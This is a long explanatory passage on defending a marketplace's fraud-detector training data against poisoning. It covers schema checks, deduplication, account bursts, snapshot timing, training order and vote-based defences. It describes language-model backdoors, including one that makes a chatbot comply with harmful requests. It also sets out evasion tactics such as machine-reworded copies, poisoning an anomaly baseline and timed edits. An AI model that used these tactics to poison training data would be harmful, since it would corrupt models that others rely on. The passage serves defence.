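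Compression is a less certain defence against backdoors. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, found that many invisible triggers also depend on fine detail and that stronger compression made them much less effective. But an attacker who controls how the file is compressed can preserve the trigger, or use the pattern of lost detail as a new one. The marketplace therefore has good reason to re-encode every photo with its own settings, although a trigger designed to survive one round of compression may well survive another.

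The best-known test involves two free programs for artists. *Glaze* slightly alters a picture so that image generators fail to learn the artist's style, while *Nightshade* alters it so that they learn something false, such as linking a word to the wrong kind of picture. The paper *Nightshade* (2023) presents this as a deterrent to companies that scrape images without permission, and reports that a small number of altered pictures can be enough to mislead a generator.

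Simple cleaning was not always enough. *Glaze* (2023) reported that smoothing the pixels did not remove its protection. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) got past this protection with "noisy upscaling", which adds noise and then enlarges the picture with an image generator. The method also worked against an updated version of Glaze.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, took a more targeted approach. Because the protection programs are public, anyone can run them on clean pictures and study what they add. LightShed learns these patterns from such examples. Given a new picture $x$, it estimates the added pattern $\hat{\delta}$ and subtracts it:

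$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat{\delta}$$

LightShed detected 99.98% of the pictures altered by Nightshade, with no false positives, and removed the poison effectively. One trained model also worked on several different protection programs. A general outlier test is likely to perform much worse, because LightShed had examples of the alterations it was meant to detect, and defenders would not get these from an attacker who kept the poisoning software private.

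Newer tools may not need examples. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) prompted general-purpose image models to remove the noise. In eight case studies covering six protection schemes, this worked better than the specialised attacks. The marketplace should still be wary of using this method on training photos, because an image model that redraws a watch might also straighten the crooked logo that shows the watch is fake.

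Throwing out a flagged picture is often better than cleaning it. *Nightshade* notes that filtering its altered pictures out of training would give artists what they wanted anyway. Cleaning the pictures and training on them would override the artists' objection. If an attacker altered the picture, cleaning it keeps a record from a source that has already tried to manipulate the model, and the label may also be false.

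### Numbers, units and scales

"1.200" means one thousand two hundred in Germany and 1.2 in the United States. "03/04" can mean 4 March or 3 April, depending on the country. The marketplace should convert each value according to the seller's stated locale and currency, and hold back values that remain ambiguous rather than guess, because a wrong guess produces a valid number that later checks will accept. It should convert prices at the exchange rate for the listing's date, since using today's rate for old prices would shift the baseline whenever currencies moved.

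Many models and anomaly scores also need features on similar scales, or a price in the thousands would swamp a seller rating out of five. A common method maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - \min}{\max - \min}$$

One extreme value can distort this scaling. Suppose genuine prices in a category run from 50 to 150. On that scale a price of 500 becomes 4.5, far outside the normal range. If a single listing at 100,000 gets into the baseline, the same 500 becomes 0.0045, and all the genuine prices fall between 0 and 0.001. A check that flags differences larger than 0.1 would then not flag the price of 500.

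Scaling with the median and the MAD avoids this. Fixed limits for each category also work, as long as the screen flags values outside them before clipping them. Otherwise a price of 100,000 is scaled to 1, the same as a price of 150.

### What normalisation costs

Some languages need the characters that a filter would delete. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names" without one. Removing a similar character misspells the Malayalam word for "eyewitness" and makes the "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" look wrong in Sinhala. The standard therefore includes rules for keeping these characters only where the script needs them. Emoji need an exception too, because a family emoji is several people linked by zero-width joiners and splits into separate emoji without them.

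NFC and NFKC don't change plain English letters, digits or punctuation, so they leave most computer code intact. But many pipelines also collapse repeated spaces or convert everything to lower case, which can break a Python program because indentation and capital letters matter in Python.

Normalisation can also destroy evidence of manipulation. A Cyrillic letter inside an English word is rare in honest listings, but once the pipeline has replaced it, no anomaly score can take it into account. The marketplace should keep the raw records, count what each step changes, and compare those counts with past data. If 40% of a new seller's English titles contain invisible characters and almost no earlier English titles did, the new titles are worth inspecting, even if they look ordinary after cleaning.

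The rules change over time. Skeletons can differ between versions of Unicode, so the marketplace would have to recompute its stored ones when moving from version 17 to version 18, which the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) brought in. Any change to the normalisation rules means reprocessing the baseline from the raw records. Otherwise old and new listings will differ simply because the pipeline treated them differently. Joining two normalised strings can also produce one that is not normalised, so a pipeline that combines title and description should normalise the result again.

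The live system has to normalise data in the same way as the training pipeline. If the marketplace strips invisible characters from its training data but not from live listings, a fraudster can add them to a live title to create words that weren't in the detector's training data. If it strips them only from live listings, the model can learn a backdoor that stays inactive because the live system deletes its trigger. The backdoor would start working as soon as somebody changed the live filter or reused the model in another system. For images, a different resizing method is enough to create a mismatch, so the marketplace should use the same code and settings in both places.

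## Checking format, ranges and agreement between fields

After normalising the listings, the marketplace compares each one with its schema, the written rules for each field. The schema might look like this:

| Field | Rule |
|---|---|
| Text | Present; 10 to 5,000 characters |
| Price | Present; a number; within the category's range (5 to 20,000 for watches) |
| Category | Present; one of 40 known categories |
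| Seller | Present; "S-" and eight digits; matches an existing account |
| Date | Present; within the past week; not before the seller's account opened |
| Label | Present; "fraudulent" or "legitimate" |
| Text and category | A model that predicts the category from the text gives the stated one at least a 1% chance |

Most of these rules apply to a single field, but some involve more than one. For example, the price range depends on the category, and the last rule compares the category with the text.

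Staff could write this schema in an afternoon. But *Data Infrastructure for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2018) reports that many of Google's machine-learning pipelines have thousands of fields. Large companies have therefore built tools that draft the rules from past data.

### Drafting rules from past data

Amazon's open-source tool is called Deequ, and Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, describe how it suggests rules. If a field was never empty in the past data, Deequ suggests making it compulsory. If the field was sometimes empty, Deequ estimates how often it is normally filled in and suggests the lower end of a confidence interval as the minimum. Suppose 9,200 of 10,000 past listings name a brand. With a 95% interval, the minimum is

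$$0.92 - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.915,$$

so a batch passes if at least 91.5% of its listings name a brand. For a field of numbers, Deequ suggests a range, such as "never negative". For a field with only a few different values, it suggests a list of allowed ones, and if the values hardly ever repeat, it suggests that they must be unique.

Schelter and colleagues used Deequ to draft rules from 10% of a dataset and checked them on the rest. All the rules held for a set of Reddit comments, but two failed for a set of 5,180 Twitter users. The first was a list of allowed languages, which covered 99.1% of the remaining users but left out rarer languages such as Turkish and Hungarian. This rule was still useful, because it led them to find the same language stored as both "en-gb" and "en-GB". The second rule, that no two users had posted the same number of messages,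 plainly reflected a coincidence in the sample. Deequ dropped it because a small model that scores suggested rules by the field's name gave it a 2% chance of being right.

### Google's production system

By 2018, Google's system was checking more than a petabyte of data a day. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) report in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that a year later, hundreds of product teams were using it on several petabytes a day. Google has released it as open-source software called TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV).

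TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV) calculates statistics for each field in the existing data and drafts a schema from them. The draft is deliberately loose, because a schema that fits one dataset too closely will flag ordinary new data. Engineers own the schema, and TensorFlow's guide strongly advises them to review the draft and add what they know about the data.

In an example schema from Breck and colleagues, the field "event" must appear in every record with exactly one value, either "click" or "conversion". An anomaly is any mismatch between the schema and the new data, such as a field that is missing too often, text in place of a number, or a value that isn't on the list. The schema can also record that a text field holds numbers, or that two fields share one list of values. Each field can be marked with a stage, such as experimental or production, because an anomaly in a production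 field is more serious.

These checks use statistics for the whole batch. In TensorFlow's list of anomalies, a yes/no field stored as 0 or 1 fails if the highest value in the data is above 1. A failure shows that something is wrong, but the marketplace would still need to find the listing responsible.

Every anomaly produces an alert, and Google's engineers wanted alerts that somebody could act on. Knowing that 10% of records have no label is more useful than knowing that "the label does not satisfy the schema". If the data might have changed, the alert includes a suggested edit to the schema. For example, when the value "impressions" appears in the "event" field, TFDV suggests adding it to the field's list of allowed values. An engineer should accept the edit only if they know that the product has started recording impressions, and should otherwise find out where the value came from.

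TFDV can also generate random records that fit the schema and run the training code on them. If the code takes the logarithm of a price and the schema allows a price of zero, the test exposes the problem before the code receives a real listing with that price.

TFDV has caught some serious mistakes. One Google team used machine learning to improve how its apps collect customer feedback. TFDV showed that one field had values in the live data that never appeared in the training data. The live values were in lower case and the training values in mixed case, because separate programs produced them. The team converted the training values to lower case, which measurably improved the model. Another team was moving to a new platform when TFDV reported that many training records had missing fields. The team traced this to a bug in the program that generated the records.

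### Limits learned from past quality figures

Deequ has many of the same checks. In an example from *Deequ*, by Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues, a film trailer must last between 30 and 300 seconds. This rule catches a supplier who switches to milliseconds and a program that fills in missing lengths with zero. When a check fails, the pipeline can quarantine the data and notify an engineer.

Some limits are harder to choose in advance, such as the number of listings in a normal week. For these, Deequ can store statistics for each batch and compare new batches with past ones. One of its standard methods keeps a running mean and standard deviation. In one example, a batch triggers a warning if its size is more than three standard deviations from the past mean, and an error if it is more than four.

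Schelter and colleagues also tried this on deliberate misbehaviour, looking for days when a Reddit discussion board's share of posts marked as controversial was more than three standard deviations above its past mean. A few boards had clear spikes, and Reddit also had many deleted users on those days, which suggested that trolls were responsible. But somebody poisoning a dataset, unlike most trolls, does not want to be noticed.

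### Rules that link fields

A shop might use a simple rule to link product type and size, such as allowing T-shirts only in sizes S, M and L. Other linking rules require a start time to be earlier than an end time, or a customer number to exist in the customer table.

Free text needs a different approach, because nobody can list every valid description of a watch. Deequ can train a model to predict one field from others. On 845,000 fashion products from ten brands, a simple model predicted the brand from the product name with an F1 score of over 97% (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). Adding the description and two other fields raised the score to 99.5%. If the score falls on new data, the fields no longer agree as they used to.

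That score describes the whole field, so a few bad records hardly affect it. Suppose the marketplace's model normally predicts 99.5% of categories correctly and the batch fails if accuracy is below 99%. If the attacker puts all 1,000 listings in the wrong category, accuracy falls to about 98.5% and the batch fails. If the attacker miscategorises only 400, accuracy is still 99.1% and the batch passes. The marketplace's schema therefore applies the rule to each listing separately.

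### Patterns for codes and dates

Lists of allowed values work badly for fields such as dates. If all the past dates are from March 2019, a list of them rejects every date from April. In *Auto-Validate*, Song and He (2021) found that TFDV's suggested rules, used without human review, raised false alarms on over 90% of the text fields in Microsoft's production data, while Deequ's raised them on over 20%.

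A format check can instead use a pattern inferred from past data. For the value "Mar 01 2019", the pattern "Mar, two digits, 2019" is too narrow, "any characters" would accept everything, and "three letters, two digits, four digits" is about right. Choosing a pattern is difficult because a single column of dates and times can fit more than three billion of them.

Their solution was to look at how each candidate pattern performs on other columns. They collected about seven million columns from Microsoft's data. For a pattern $h$ and another column $D$, they calculate the share of values that do not match:

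$$\text{Imp}_D(h) = \frac{\text{number of values in } D \text{ that do not match } h}{\text{number of values in } D}$$

Suppose every time in the new column ends in "AM", and one candidate pattern requires this. If a similar column has twelve times and two end in "PM", the share that doesn't match is 2/12. For a pattern that allows any two letters there, the share is 0. The average of these shares over all columns with at least one match estimates how often the pattern would reject valid data. The method picks the pattern with the lowest average, provided that the average is under a set limit and enough columns match. It then raises an alarm only if the share of non-matching values in new data is significantly higher than before. A rise from 0.1% to 0.11% would not normally trigger an alarm, but a rise to 5% would.

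No pattern method was useful for 429 of the 1,000 test columns, often because they contained ordinary language. On the other 571, 96% of the inferred rules raised no false alarm, and the method caught 88% of the bad data on average. However, the bad data came from other columns, as if somebody had mixed up two fields. In the marketplace, patterns are useful for checking seller numbers and dates but can't distinguish honest titles from dishonest ones. An attacker's seller number will also match the pattern, because the marketplace issued it.

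*Auto-Test* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) learns rules from large collections of tables. The rules describe what a column means rather than how its values are written, and they can find errors in a new table without an expert having to write rules for it.

### Five listings

The marketplace now runs five listings through its schema:

| Listing | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A gold watch with "ask seller" as its price | Stopped | The price is not a number |
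| A watch priced at 2,000,000 | Stopped | The limit for watches is 20,000 |
| "Mountain bike, 21 gears", listed under watches at 150 | Stopped | The text does not fit the category |
| A counterfeit watch at 150, labelled "legitimate" | Passes | Every field has an allowed value |
| An honest listing for a smart ring at 250, in the category "smart rings" | Stopped | The category is not on the list |

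The bicycle would have passed if the schema had checked each field separately, because 150 is a normal price for a watch and "watches" is a valid category.

The counterfeit watch passes because the schema only requires the label to be one of two values, and "legitimate" is one of them. Schelter and colleagues give a similar example with a product's colour. A check can reject "XL" because it isn't a colour, but "blue" is valid even if the product is red, so somebody has to look at the product to find the error.

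A model that predicted the label from the other fields, as the marketplace does with the category, would be a fraud detector, which is what the marketplace is trying to train. If the marketplace held back every listing whose label disagreed with last week's detector, it would catch some flipped labels. It would also hold back correctly labelled examples of new frauds that the detector misses, which are the examples the marketplace most needs for training.

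The smart ring listing is a false positive. The marketplace opened the category on Monday, but nobody updated the schema, so every honest listing in that category will fail the format check until someone does.

### When the attacker knows the rules

Engineers built these tools to catch accidents, such as a bug that turns seconds into milliseconds. An attacker can deliberately keep values under 300. Much of the marketplace's schema is easy to work out, because the submission form lists the categories and shows an error when a field is wrong, and public listings show the usual prices. An attacker can also submit a few test listings and see which ones appear. Researchers who design poisoned data can search for the most damaging records that still satisfy a given set of rules.

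The other weakness is a schema that updates itself. If the marketplace automatically adds new brand names to its allowed list, an attacker's invented brand fails the check in the first week but passes in the second. With TFDV, an engineer has to approve the change, but the tool suggests the edit, which makes it easy to approve without much thought. The reviewer should therefore see who supplied the new value. Three hundred listings from established sellers probably reflect a new product, while the same number from three accounts opened last week may not.

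Limits learned from past figures can have the same problem, as a test of Glue Data Quality shows. This managed service from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, is built on Deequ. It recommends rules and can identify the individual records that fail them. AWS's *Data Quality Definition Language (DQDL) reference* lists rules for ranges, allowed values, text patterns, conditions that depend on other fields, and comparisons with earlier runs. The service also has a machine-learning detector for unusual figures, which AWS made free for data-processing jobs in August 2026.

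Ishikawa (2026), in *[Update] I tried out anomaly detection with the new FIXED mode*, gave this detector four batches of 100, 102, 97 and 101 rows, followed by one of 30. Its expected range was 96 to 103 rows, so it correctly flagged the last batch. But the job still succeeded with a quality score of 100%, because anomalies don't count towards the score. The service then retrained the detector with the 30 included as a normal value. AWS's documentation confirms that this happens unless someone explicitly excludes the value.

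As with the planted prices described earlier, one extreme value can greatly widen the accepted range. If the limits are three standard deviations from the mean, the four normal batches give a range of about 94 to 106 rows. Including the batch of 30 widens it to between 2 and 170. AWS calculates its range differently, so its range might widen less, but an attacker who triggers one ignored alert could still make the next attack easier.

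Elementary, a data-monitoring tool, by default includes the period it is testing when it calculates the expected range. Databricks Labs' *Row Anomaly Detection* warns that its detector learns any anomalies in its training data as normal. The marketplace should change these defaults where it can, so that a flagged value stays out of the baseline until somebody approves it. It should also make sure that an alert stops the job. On AWS this means using the *DetectAnomalies* rule, which fails when it finds an anomaly, instead of only collecting the figures.

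### What the rules still prevent

The schema limits how much harm one record can do by restricting which values are accepted. Suppose the detector uses the average price in a category, where genuine listings average 100, and an attacker supplies 1% of the listings. Without a price limit, listings at 1,000,000 would raise the average to about 10,100. With a limit of 500, the attacker can raise it only to 104. Most models depend on their data in more complicated ways than an average does, but extreme values often have an outsized effect on them too.

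The rules also force attackers to imitate real records. To plant a trigger phrase in 1,000 listings, an attacker has to give each one a believable description that fits its category, a normal price and a valid seller account. Language models now make the descriptions easy to write, so the accounts are probably the larger obstacle.

Format checks stop careless attacks. Even a generous length limit would have blocked the oversized emails in the broad attack on SpamBayes. The attacker could have split the same words among many short emails, but would then have had to get far more emails into the training data.

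These methods take very little computation. Deequ trained its brand-prediction model on all 845,000 products in under ten seconds, and Song and He's method infers a pattern for a column in under a tenth of a second on average. The marketplace can therefore check every listing against the schema and save slower methods for those that pass.

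## Sorting records, removing duplicates and fixing their order

The schema checks one listing at a time, so 300 copies of a valid listing all pass. To find them, the marketplace has to compare listings with each other, which takes much less computation once they are sorted. Sorting by content puts copies side by side, and sorting by seller and time makes bursts from new accounts easy to see. The marketplace also has to choose the order in which the model trains on the listings, because an attacker who controls that order can damage the model even when the data is clean.

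### Exact copies

Repeating a poisoned record strengthens its effect, because each copy pushes the model in the same direction. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the source of the 250-document figure mentioned earlier, found that 100 documents were too few. An attacker who has written one effective poisoned record therefore has a reason to submit it many times.

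To find exact copies, the pipeline computes a hash of each record, a short code derived from its content. Identical records have identical hashes, while changing a single character produces a completely different one. Sorting the hashes puts copies next to each other, so the pipeline only needs to compare neighbours. For 100,000 listings, that takes 99,999 comparisons after sorting, whereas comparing every pair would take about five billion.

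Copied passages can also appear inside longer records. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found them by joining all the text and sorting every ending of it alphabetically. For the word "banana", this gives "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The repeated "ana" is easy to spot because two neighbours start with it. The researchers removed repeated passages of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words). In C4, one 61-word sentence occurred more than 60,000 times. Models trained on the deduplicated data reproduced memorised text about ten times less often.

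### Near-copies

Two listings that differ by one word have different hashes. The usual way to match them is to break each text into short overlapping runs of words and measure how many runs they share. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of runs, their similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose a seller posts the same 100-word description twice, with one word in the middle changed. Each version contains 96 five-word runs, and the changed word appears in five of them. The versions therefore share 91 runs out of 101 different ones, so their similarity is 91/101, or 0.90.

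Calculating this similarity for five billion pairs would be slow, so most pipelines estimate it with MinHash, which hashes every run in a text and keeps only the smallest hash. Each of the 101 runs is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the two versions get the same result only if they share that run. The chance of a match therefore equals the similarity.

Repeating this with 64 different hash functions gives each text a list of 64 numbers. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of old Polish texts, splits the list into eight bands of eight numbers. Two texts become a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band, and sorting the texts by each band finds these pairs quickly. A band matches with probability $s^8$ if the similarity is $s$, so the chance that at least one of the eight matches is

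$$1 - (1 - s^8)^8.$$

For the 100-word description, with the changed words spread well apart, this gives:

| Words changed | Runs shared | Similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 of 101 | 0.90 | 99% |
| 2 | 86 of 106 | 0.81 | 81% |
| 4 | 76 of 116 | 0.66 | 24% |
| 8 | 56 of 136 | 0.41 | Under 1% |

Pipelines usually check the candidate duplicates again. *Wieszcz-XIX* counts a pair as duplicates only if the similarity is at least 0.8, so changing four words is enough to avoid a match. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs exact hashing, then MinHash, then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The pipeline skips the last step for some very long or repetitive documents, and its designers accept some false positives in return for speed.

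### Reworded copies

Lightly rewording the copies of a passage barely weakens the effect of repeating it. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) put ten versions of a 100-token passage into a book and fine-tuned a language model on it. They did this for 100 passages, then measured how well a test could tell them from passages the model had never seen. The AUC was 0.90 for ten exact copies, 0.87 when four tokens were replaced in each reworded version, and 0.68 when 32 were replaced. A single exact copy gave an AUC of 0.59. Four well-spaced replacements were also enough to get past a filter that removes repeated runs of 50 tokens.

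A technique meant to help authors detect the use of their work could also help attackers evade duplicate removal. Language models can easily produce 300 rewordings of a text that share almost no five-word sequences. Duplicate removal therefore stops attackers who copy and paste, but only slightly increases the work for those who reword their text.

Removal may also miss the most heavily repeated text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that, among passages that originally appeared fewer than 35 times, removing exact duplicates cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. Removal did not help with passages that appeared more than about 100 times, probably because some near-copies always get through.

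When the marketplace removes duplicates, it should keep the oldest copy. *Wieszcz-XIX* keeps the longest, which makes sense for old books, but on a marketplace this rule would let an attacker copy an honest listing, add a sentence and have the pipeline throw out the original. The marketplace should also compare each batch with earlier ones, or an attacker could get duplicates through by submitting one copy a week. If two copies have different labels, somebody should look at both, because one of the labels is probably wrong.

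Some pipelines restore some repetition after removing duplicates. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web dataset, keeps one document from each cluster of near-duplicates and uses the cluster's size to decide how often to repeat that document in training. This can help when popular pages tend to be good. On a marketplace, it would restore some of the weight of an attacker's copies.

Honest sellers produce near-copies too. Lee and colleagues noticed that many near-duplicates were computer-generated pages that differed only in details such as places, products and dates. Listings from shops that paste in the manufacturer's description are also much alike. Removing these listings loses real information about prices and sellers, so the marketplace might keep a few from each cluster and limit how many come from each seller.

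### Bursts from new or linked accounts

An attacker who rewords listings still needs accounts to post them from. Suppose the attacker opens 40 seller accounts and posts 25 listings from each, all within two hours. Every listing is valid and no two are alike. The marketplace normally receives about 600 listings an hour, and accounts less than a week old post 2% of them.

| What the marketplace counts | Normal | During the burst |
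|---|---|---|
| All listings per hour | 595 | 1,095 |
| Listings per hour from accounts under a week old | 12 | 512 |
| Seller accounts paid through one bank account | 1 or 2 | 40 |

The total less than doubles, which could happen on a busy evening, but the number from new accounts rises more than fortyfold. Sorting the records by payment details, address or device can then show that these accounts are linked.

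A patient attacker would spread the listings over the whole week. The hourly figure for new accounts would rise only from 12 to 18, which is easy to miss, but the shared bank account would still expose the attacker. To hide this link, the attacker would need 40 bank accounts, or accounts bought from other people, and would have to open them early enough that they no longer look new.

An honest shop may upload its whole stock on its first day, so a burst doesn't prove an attack. The marketplace can limit how many listings from one group of linked accounts enter the training data each week instead of rejecting them all. With a limit of 20, only 20 of the attacker's 1,000 listings would enter that week. However, the detector would also learn less from large honest sellers.

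### Snapshots and pages that change

Attackers can also exploit the timing of data collection. The expired-domain and Wikipedia attacks described earlier come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023).

An attacker could have bought enough expired domains for $60 a year to control 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. In a simulated attack, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The attacker could not change the captions stored with the web addresses, so the researchers picked images whose captions already suited the attack, from domains costing $1,000 in total. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

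The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, so anyone downloading the pictures can discard those that have changed. This gives complete protection against swapped pictures but also discards many harmless ones. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate such changes, but attackers can design a different picture with the same perceptual hash. The marketplace can avoid the problem by storing the photos themselves.

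Wikipedia copied its English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month, in order of article number, so an attacker could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would copy a given article. Editors took more than an hour to undo roughly a third of bad edits, so a well-timed edit had a fair chance of getting into the permanent copy. On this basis, an attacker could have altered an estimated 6.5% of the English articles in the copy. For other languages, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

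Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order over a whole day. If editors need 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, an attacker who doesn't know when each article will be copied fails for about $1 - 2.5/24$, or 90%, of articles. This assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit. The alternative is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Editors undo about half of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting would remove most of the vandalism that otherwise gets through.

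The marketplace has the same weakness if it closes each batch at midnight on Sunday. A fraudulent listing posted at 11.50 p.m. enters the training data as "legitimate" because no buyer has had time to complain. Waiting two weeks before using any listing would correct many of these labels, but the detector would learn about new frauds two weeks later.

### The order of training

Most neural networks learn from small groups of records, called mini-batches. After each one, the training software adjusts the model's settings slightly to reduce its errors. Each adjustment starts from where the previous one left the model, so the order affects the result. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the settings after $N$ mini-batches as

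$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j} g_j + \eta^2 \sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's settings and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. The gradient $g_j$ measures how the error on mini-batch $j$ changes as the settings change, and $H_j$ measures how that gradient changes, both at the starting settings $\theta_1$. The first sum is the same whatever order the mini-batches come in, but the second depends on their order because it pairs each mini-batch with all those before it.

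Their attacker trains a small model on the same data, ranks the records by how badly this model handles them, and feeds them unaltered to the real model in an order based on that ranking. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.5% to between 78% and 80% when the attacker only rearranged whole mini-batches, and to 31% or less when the attacker also chose which images went together. Those last figures came from the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still watching. After that, accuracy was almost always about the level of random guessing. On a set of news articles, rearranging whole mini-batches made almost no difference, but regrouping the articles cut accuracy from 91% to as little as 57%.

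An attacker could even plant a backdoor by choosing the order of the training data, picking clean images that would adjust the model in nearly the same way as poisoned ones. With full access to the model and a trigger pattern covering the whole image, the backdoor worked 91% of the time, compared with over 99% for ordinary data poisoning. A different trigger, made of nine white lines, worked 34% of the time at best.

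These attacks require control of the software or disk that supplies the training data, which an outside seller doesn't have. But sellers choose when to post, so they have some control over the training order if a marketplace trains on records in the order they arrive. Shuffling the records removes that control.

However, shuffling does not weaken the poison itself. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* also tested where poison does most harm during fine-tuning, using a backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests. The backdoor worked best when the poison was spread evenly through the data, as it would be after shuffling. Poison placed at the end of training needed around 100 samples to work, and it mostly failed if the learning rate had been falling. It was also mostly ineffective at the beginning, because later clean training removed the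 backdoor. This suggests training on the shuffled new listings first and on verified listings last. That order may work less well for a model's initial training, where the backdoor faded only slowly.

Many developers already save their best data for last. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) got its best scores by using more curated data in the final 10% of training, but only when the learning rate stayed high until then. *Puro-2B* (2026) notes that late examples have less effect once the learning rate has dropped. Early data can have lasting effects too. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained language models of up to a billion parameters on code, mathematics or another language before English. These models ended up worse at English than models trained on English from the start. In simpler experiments with image classifiers, the effect nearly vanished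 in large models.

Order doesn't always matter this much. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that sorting text by word frequency instead of shuffling it had little effect on most skills, though it lowered scores on one type of grammar question by about 14 points.

A shuffle only helps if the attacker can't predict it. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the order. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that takes its seed from a fixed string or the system clock. The marketplace should draw a secret random seed after the batch closes and record it so that staff can repeat the training run.

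It should also shuffle before dividing the data into mini-batches. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) searched public code for one common pair of commands and found them in the wrong order in 290 files and in the right order in about 10,800. If the data is divided first, listings that arrive together stay together, so an attacker can still fill whole mini-batches.

### Splitting the data into groups that vote

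Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use hashing and sorting to guarantee that a limited number of poisoned records cannot change a prediction. The method has four steps:

1. Hash each record to assign it to one of $k$ groups.
2. Sort the records within each group.
3. Train a separate model on each group, with a fixed seed.
4. Let the models vote on each new case.

A record's group must depend only on the record itself. If the marketplace assigned listings to groups in turn, one extra listing at the start would move all the others to a different group. If a hash of each record determines its group, an inserted record changes only the group it enters. Sorting and fixed seeds then ensure that the models trained on the other groups come out identical, whatever order the records arrived in.

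One inserted record can therefore change at most one vote. The worst it can do is move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result is safe from $r$ inserted records as long as

$$n_1 - r > n_2 + r, \quad \text{or} \quad r < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}.$$

Suppose 250 models vote 170 to 80 that a listing is fraudulent. Half the gap is 45, so with 44 poisoned records the vote is still at least 126 to 124, whatever those records contain, but 45 could produce a tie. Changing an existing record counts as two changes, because it removes one record and inserts another, possibly in a different group.

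*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, so it also holds for poison that no outlier test would flag.

The price is accuracy, because each model sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi's results on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 were:

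| Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated on at least half the test images | Total training time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 | 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None | 300 minutes |

With 1,000 groups, the vote was right on fewer than half the images even without an attack. With 1,200 groups on handwritten digits, which are easier to learn from a few examples, the vote was 96% accurate and, for at least half the test images, tolerated 448 changes. A vote of 170 to 80 is therefore realistic only if a few hundred listings are enough to train a fairly good fraud detector. The marketplace would also have to run all 250 models on every new listing.

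If the attacker can change only labels, the trade-off is much better, because every model can learn general features from all records without their labels and use only the labels from its own group. With 250 groups on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy to 90%, and predictions on at least half the test images could withstand 124 changed training labels. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the original method by using each record in several groups.

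The marketplace's attacker has 1,000 listings, far more than the 44 the vote can tolerate. Tolerating 1,000 would take more than 2,000 groups, with fewer than 50 of the week's listings in each. But the marketplace could hash the seller's account number instead of the whole listing, so that everything from one account goes into the same group. The attacker's 40 accounts could then change at most 40 votes, too few to overturn the result of 170 to 80. This works only if the attacker cannot also change the labels on other sellers' listings, for instance through false complaints. The groups would also be uneven, because a few large sellers post far more than the rest.

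## Scoring each record by how far it lies from past data

The remaining listings have valid formats and include few obvious copies. To compare them with past data as a whole, the marketplace turns each one into a list of numbers called features, such as its price, the age of the seller's account and how often it uses each word. Each listing is then a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and an unusual listing lies far from the past ones.

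Koh and colleagues describe a procedure that most outlier tests share:

1. Fit a description of the baseline, such as the average of each class.
2. Use that description to compute an anomaly score for each new record.
3. Set a threshold, often a separate one for each class.
4. Drop the records that reach the threshold.
5. Train the model on the rest.

In their experiments, the defender has no separate baseline and fits the description to the same mixture of clean and poisoned data it then filters. A marketplace with a clean baseline is in a better position, because new poisoned data cannot influence the description used to filter it.

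### Five detectors

Koh and colleagues tested five detectors, which differ in how they describe the data and compute the score. In the formulas below, $x$ is a record's features, $y$ is its label, and $\mu_y$ is the class centre, the average of the records with that label.

The simplest score is the distance to the class centre:

$$s(x,y) = \lVert x - \mu_y \rVert$$

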